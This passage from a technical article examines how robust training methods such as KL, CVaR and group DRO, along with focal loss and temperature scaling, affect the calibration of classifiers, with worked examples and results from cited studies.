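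### Overfitting against underconfidence

*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2025) explains how ordinary training produces overconfidence. If no two training inputs are identical and the model is flexible enough, it minimizes log loss by giving every recorded label a probability of 1.

Suppose a network memorises its training labels on the reference population, and then gives each new case the label of a random training case of the same kind. It predicts 1 for 90% of A cases and 60% of B cases, and 0 for the rest. The positive rate is 78% among cases predicted 1 and 66% among cases predicted 0, so the ECE is 0.33. Recalibration could only change the two predictions to 0.78 and 0.66, which separate the cases much less well than the true rates of 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. Memorising the labels therefore reduces refinement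 as well as calibration.

Real networks are less extreme. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) reports that networks trained with log loss often need a temperature between 1.5 and 3 to become calibrated on new data, so their log-odds are 1.5 to 3 times too large. A network whose log-odds were twice as large as they should be would predict 0.99 on A and 0.69 on B.

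The next table adds a KL adversary, on the assumption that the adversary divides what the network would have predicted without it by the ideal temperature. The two effects may not combine this simply in a real network.

| Temperature from robust training | ECE if ERM is calibrated | ECE if ERM's log-odds are twice too large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 0 | 0.090 |
| 1.5 | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0 |
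| 3 | 0.145 | 0.060 |

The ECE in the last column is zero only because the two errors are equally strong. If more training data reduced the overfitting, so that the log-odds were only 1.2 times too large, ERM's ECE would fall from 0.090 to 0.026, but the ECE with a robust temperature of 2 would rise from zero to 0.075.

Overfitting also varies between groups within a population. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using group DRO and a strong penalty on the network's weights. Its training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by 15.4 percentage points in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 in the largest. An adversary that cancels the overconfidence in one of these groups will probably leave the other miscalibrated.

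### Where caution and calibration conflict

Cui and colleagues studied both situations on synthetic data, using a measure they call the fragility index. Draw one positive and one negative case at random, and let the ranking error $\varepsilon$ be the prediction for the negative case minus the prediction for the positive one. The index is the smallest $k$ for which the expected ranking error, under any shifted distribution, stays below a target plus $k$ times the size of the shift. With KL divergence and a target of zero, it is the smallest $k$ that satisfies

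$$k\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\varepsilon/k}\bigr]\le 0.$$

The left side is the tilted loss with $t=1/k$, applied to ranking errors. Confident mistakes therefore dominate it.

In their first experiment, Cui and colleagues compared five kinds of model, each with a temperature fitted on validation data. They knew the true probabilities, so they measured the root-mean-square gap between those and the predictions. The table shows averages over 50 runs for three of the five models.

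| Model | Training accuracy | Test AUC | Fragility index | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 86.7% | 0.814 | 0.194 | 0.279 |
| Neural network | 98.4% | 0.788 | 0.203 | 0.299 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 100.0% | 0.775 | 0.210 | 0.309 |

The models that fitted the training data more closely were more fragile and had less accurate probabilities. In a second experiment, a stronger weight penalty on the neural network lowered the probability error from 0.300 to 0.284. The fragility index fell only from 0.203 to 0.197, a change much smaller than its standard deviation across runs of about 0.05.

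The third experiment started from the true probabilities and pulled them all towards 1/2:

$$p_r(x)=\tfrac12+r\bigl(p(x)-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

Reducing $r$ from 1 to 0.5 lowered the fragility index from 0.146 to 0.073 but raised the probability error from zero to 0.195. Accuracy stayed at 86.0% and AUC at 0.939. Anyone who chose among these predictors by the fragility index alone would pick the least confident one. Even the true probabilities have an index above zero, because a case with a 99% chance of being positive is occasionally negative.

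The third experiment gives the clearest evidence about calibration. The probability error in the first two measures refinement as well as calibration. For example, a model that predicts 0.75 for everyone in the reference population is calibrated but has an error of 0.15. Since Cui and colleagues had already fitted a temperature to each model, much of the difference between the models was probably due to refinement. AUC, which a temperature cannot change, also fell.

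### Focal loss

Focal loss also gives more weight to hard examples without using an uncertainty set. If the model gives the actual label a probability $q$, the loss is

$$-(1-q)^\gamma\log q,$$

with $\gamma=0$ for ordinary log loss. The extra factor shrinks the loss on examples that the model already predicts well. For $\gamma>0$ the loss is not proper. In Komisarenko and Kull's example, 80 of 100 identical cases are positive, and the best prediction at $\gamma=2$ is about 0.62.

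They prove that, for a yes-or-no label, focal loss combines a proper loss with a fixed, increasing map. If a model that minimises focal loss predicts $q$, the true odds are

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{\gamma}\frac{q-\gamma(1-q)\log(1-q)}{(1-q)-\gamma q\log q}.$$

At $\gamma=2$ the ideal predictions for the reference population are 0.69 on A and 0.54 on B. Both correspond to a temperature of about 2.7, so the effect is close to that of a KL penalty with $\lambda=0.6$. Komisarenko and Kull find that, in general, mapping such predictions back to the true probabilities is almost the same as multiplying their log-odds by $0.95\gamma+0.85$, with an error below 0.001 in the probabilities.

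The weight that focal loss gives an example depends only on the prediction for that example, whereas the weights in a KL, chi-squared or CVaR ball also depend on the other examples. Under focal loss, the ideal prediction on A therefore stays at 0.69 whatever else is in the data.

Applying the map to the outputs of an ideal network would give calibrated probabilities on the training data, but users normally leave it out. Komisarenko and Kull argue that the resulting underconfidence on the training data offsets overconfidence on new data. They cite a large comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues, in which networks trained with focal loss were better calibrated on test data than those trained with log loss. The best temperature after training with focal loss was often close to 1.

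The best strength varies widely. Mukhoti and colleagues recommended $\gamma=3$, but in another study $\gamma=10$ gave both the lowest log loss and the lowest ECE on one dataset. An ideal model at $\gamma=10$ would predict about 0.55 on A, which is almost useless as a probability. The formula for the ideal model therefore predicts an overfitted network's confidence poorly, and the same caution applies to the temperature $1+1/\lambda$ for KL balls.

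### Networks that fit every training label

If a network fits every training label with near certainty, robust training may not change its confidence. With a KL penalty, the adversary's weights are proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, so when every loss is close to zero, the weights are nearly equal and the method reduces to ERM. The convergence proof by Fidon and colleagues covers very wide networks, which can usually fit all their training labels, so weighted sampling may make little difference in the cases the proof covers.

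With a ball instead of a penalty, the weights can stay unequal, because the adversary still favours the examples with the highest losses however small those losses are. But unequal weights also matter less and less as training goes on. Let $m$ be the log-odds that the network gives to an example's actual label. When $m$ is large, the log loss is about $e^{-m}$, and a weight of $r$ changes it to

$$r\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\log r)}.$$

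Giving an example ten times the weight therefore has the same effect as lowering its log-odds $m$ by 2.3, which is a big change when $m$ is 2 but a small one when $m$ is 50. For a linear model that can separate the training labels perfectly, gradient descent on log loss makes every $m$ grow without limit, and the decision boundary converges to the same one for any fixed positive weights. Deep networks are more complicated, but Sagawa and colleagues found similar behaviour in two of three tasks.

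The tasks were classifying the waterbird photographs, identifying blond hair in CelebA, and deciding in MultiNLI whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group.

| Training | Task | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| | CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% |
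| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| | CelebA | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Stopped early | Waterbirds | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| | CelebA | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, both methods classified at least 99% of the worst group's training cases correctly. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO gave no improvement in this setting, but it gained 17 points on Waterbirds. The smallest group in Waterbirds has only 56 training photographs, and group DRO's weights may have influenced what the network learned about them before the losses became negligible.

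The large gains came from regularisation that stopped the networks from fitting every label. The strong penalty used 10,000 times the usual coefficient on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Penalties this strong also limit confidence, as does early stopping, so a fair test of group DRO's effect on calibration would compare it with ERM under the same regularisation. These results measure only accuracy, so they cannot provide that comparison.

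### ECE measurements

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues' ensemble of CVaR-trained networks had an ECE 0.0013 lower than that of an ordinary ensemble, and the standard deviations over three runs were 0.0008 and 0.0004. Both ensembles were within about half a percentage point of perfect calibration, so robust training had little overconfidence to cancel. Wang and colleagues also used fairly weak adversaries because they expected stronger ones to destabilise training.

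They also tested their method on corrupted images and on tissue samples from hospitals with different scanners. When they discarded the tissue samples with the most uncertain predictions, the robust ensemble was the most accurate on the rest. This shows that its uncertainty estimates were useful for ranking cases, but not that predictions made with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time on the new scanners.

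*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a much broader comparison, which included ECE and covered over 10,000 models trained on 12 datasets with 20 methods, including group DRO, CVaR and focal loss. It found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and other measures such as worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. When the groups depend on the label, group DRO can overstate the probability of a rare label. This would produce such a trade-off, because the model would find more of the rare cases but also raise more false alarms.

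Robust training can also improve calibration when added to another method. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) finds that the Mixup settings that best protect against corrupted images can produce substantially worse calibration. For Mixup and two of its variants, adding a penalty inspired by Wasserstein DRO substantially reduced ECE and kept most of the protection. Because Mixup had already changed the networks' confidence, we can't infer from this result what the penalty would do to a network trained without Mixup.

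The effect on language models would depend on the stage of training. Mattei and Loureiro cite work suggesting that these models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training, and that fine-tuning by reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning harm their calibration. Fine-tuning often relies on a reward model trained with log loss to predict which of two answers people prefer. If developers trained an ideal reward model against a KL ball with $\lambda=1$, it would assign a 75% probability to an answer that 90% of people prefer. This could offset overconfidence from a small set of comparisons, or it could make a calibrated reward model underconfident.

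### Recalibrating on held-out data

Temperature scaling, the most common correction after training, chooses the single temperature that minimises log loss on a fresh set of labelled cases. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss is a convex function of the inverse temperature, so the best value is easy to find. At that value, the model's average log loss equals the average loss implied by its own probabilities. Because both are averages over all cases, errors on A and B can still offset each other.

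Here is what the best temperature does to four robust models on the reference population, with unlimited held-out data from the training distribution:

| Set | Predictions on A, B | Best temperature | Corrected predictions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, λ = 1 | 0.75, 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Chi-squared, η = −0.26 | 0.75, 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
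| CVaR, α = 0.7 | 0.75, 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.87, 0.67 | 0.075 | 0.049 |
| Wasserstein, fixed labels, ε = 0.05 | 0.85, 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.88, 0.67 | 0.050 | 0.046 |

Rescaling with a single temperature corrects the KL distortion exactly and the mild chi-squared distortion almost exactly. For CVaR, it improves A but makes B, which was correct before, inaccurate. For the Wasserstein ball, it hardly helps, because A has to move up and B down.

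An increasing map could correct each of the four models if its shape were unrestricted, since each model predicts a higher probability for A than for B. The correction is less accurate when the robust predictions are closer together. With the stronger chi-squared adversary at $\eta=0.2$, cases with true rates of 99% and 99.9% received predictions whose log-odds differed by only 0.2. The correction has to stretch that gap to 2.3, so an error of 0.1 in the network's log-odds becomes an error of more than 1. A case with a true rate of 99% could then receive a corrected prediction from about 97% to 99.7%.

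Recalibration cannot separate cases to which CVaR training has given the same prediction. In the earlier example where A consisted of two types, with rates of 0.85 and 0.95, changing their shared prediction from 0.75 to 0.90 lowers the average log loss on A from 0.398 to 0.325. A model that gave each type its own prediction could reach 0.311.

Temperature scaling may have no effect on a group DRO predictor. In the example where the pooled rate was 0.24 and group DRO predicted 0.50, the predicted log-odds are zero, so dividing them by any temperature leaves the prediction at 0.50. Correcting it requires adding a constant to the log-odds. Platt scaling, an older method for yes-or-no labels, fits both a constant and a multiplier.

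#### How much robustness remains

In the ideal KL case, recalibration on the training distribution removes all the robustness. The corrected model is identical to the ERM model, so its worst-case loss over the ball rises from 0.632 back to 0.679. Conversely, halving the log-odds of a calibrated ERM model gives the robust model without any robust training. With an unrestricted model and plenty of data, KL-robust training therefore seems to add nothing beyond what a user could get by choosing a temperature.

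A real network can keep some of the benefit, because robust training may change which features it relies on. Temperature scaling leaves every predicted class unchanged, so it would preserve the rise in worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 37.8% to 86.7% at any temperature. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear rescaling of a network's outputs that never changes the predicted class.

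Full recalibration might remove the robust model's accuracy gain among blond men. In the earlier example, group DRO gave blond and dark-haired men equal weight and predicted a 92% chance of blond hair for a photograph of a man whose true chance was 20%. Correcting the prediction to 20% restores calibration on the training distribution but changes the answer from blond to dark-haired. Some of the gain may come from such overstated probabilities. A user who needs both the gain and calibrated probabilities could keep the robust model's decisions and report corrected probabilities separately.

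#### Small calibration sets

Temperature scaling fails if the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro show that the loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so the fitted model assigns probability 1 to its predicted class on every input. A classifier that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of making no mistakes on a calibration set of 100 examples.

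One safeguard they suggest is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that the correction never makes the model more confident. This works for an overconfident network but not for an underconfident robust one, since every correction in the table needs a temperature below 1. Their other suggestion, to regularise the fit with a form of Laplace smoothing, avoids this problem.

Using the theoretical temperature instead of fitting one is also risky. Small batches weaken the adversary and overfitting raises confidence, so the log-odds of a network trained at $\lambda=1$ may need to be scaled by much less than the theoretical factor of 2.

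#### Recalibrating for a different population

A correction fitted on the training distribution can fail after a shift. Suppose that in a new population the rate on A falls to 0.80 while B stays at 0.60. The best single temperature for the ERM model, fitted on labelled cases from that population, is 1.54, which gives predictions of 0.81 on A and 0.57 on B. The ECE falls from 0.05 to 0.02, but the prediction on B is now too low because the temperature changes both predictions when only the rate on A had changed.

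Mattei and Loureiro describe more flexible methods in which a second network chooses a temperature for each input. Such a method could use a temperature of about 1.6 on A and 1 on B, but it would need more labelled cases, which are often scarce in a new population.

If only the mix of inputs has changed, old labelled cases are enough to recalibrate the model. The user can weight each held-out case by how much more or less common its input has become, then fit the correction to the weighted cases. This reweighting matters more when the model gives the same prediction to types with different rates. If the type with a rate of 0.85 grows from half of A to 80%, the merged group's rate falls from 0.90 to 0.87, and the old relabelling is too high. A model that predicted 0.85 for that type and 0.95 for the other would still be calibrated without correction.

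A correction can also aim to work in several populations at once. The worst-domain relabelling of Wald and colleagues does this by minimising the highest squared error across them. But this is another robust problem and can bring the distortion back. Suppose two equally large hospitals have positive rates of 0.85 and 0.95 among cases that share a prediction. Ordinary relabelling on the pooled data gives 0.90. The worst-domain method gives 0.85, the first hospital's rate, because outcomes there are harder to predict and so have the higher squared error.
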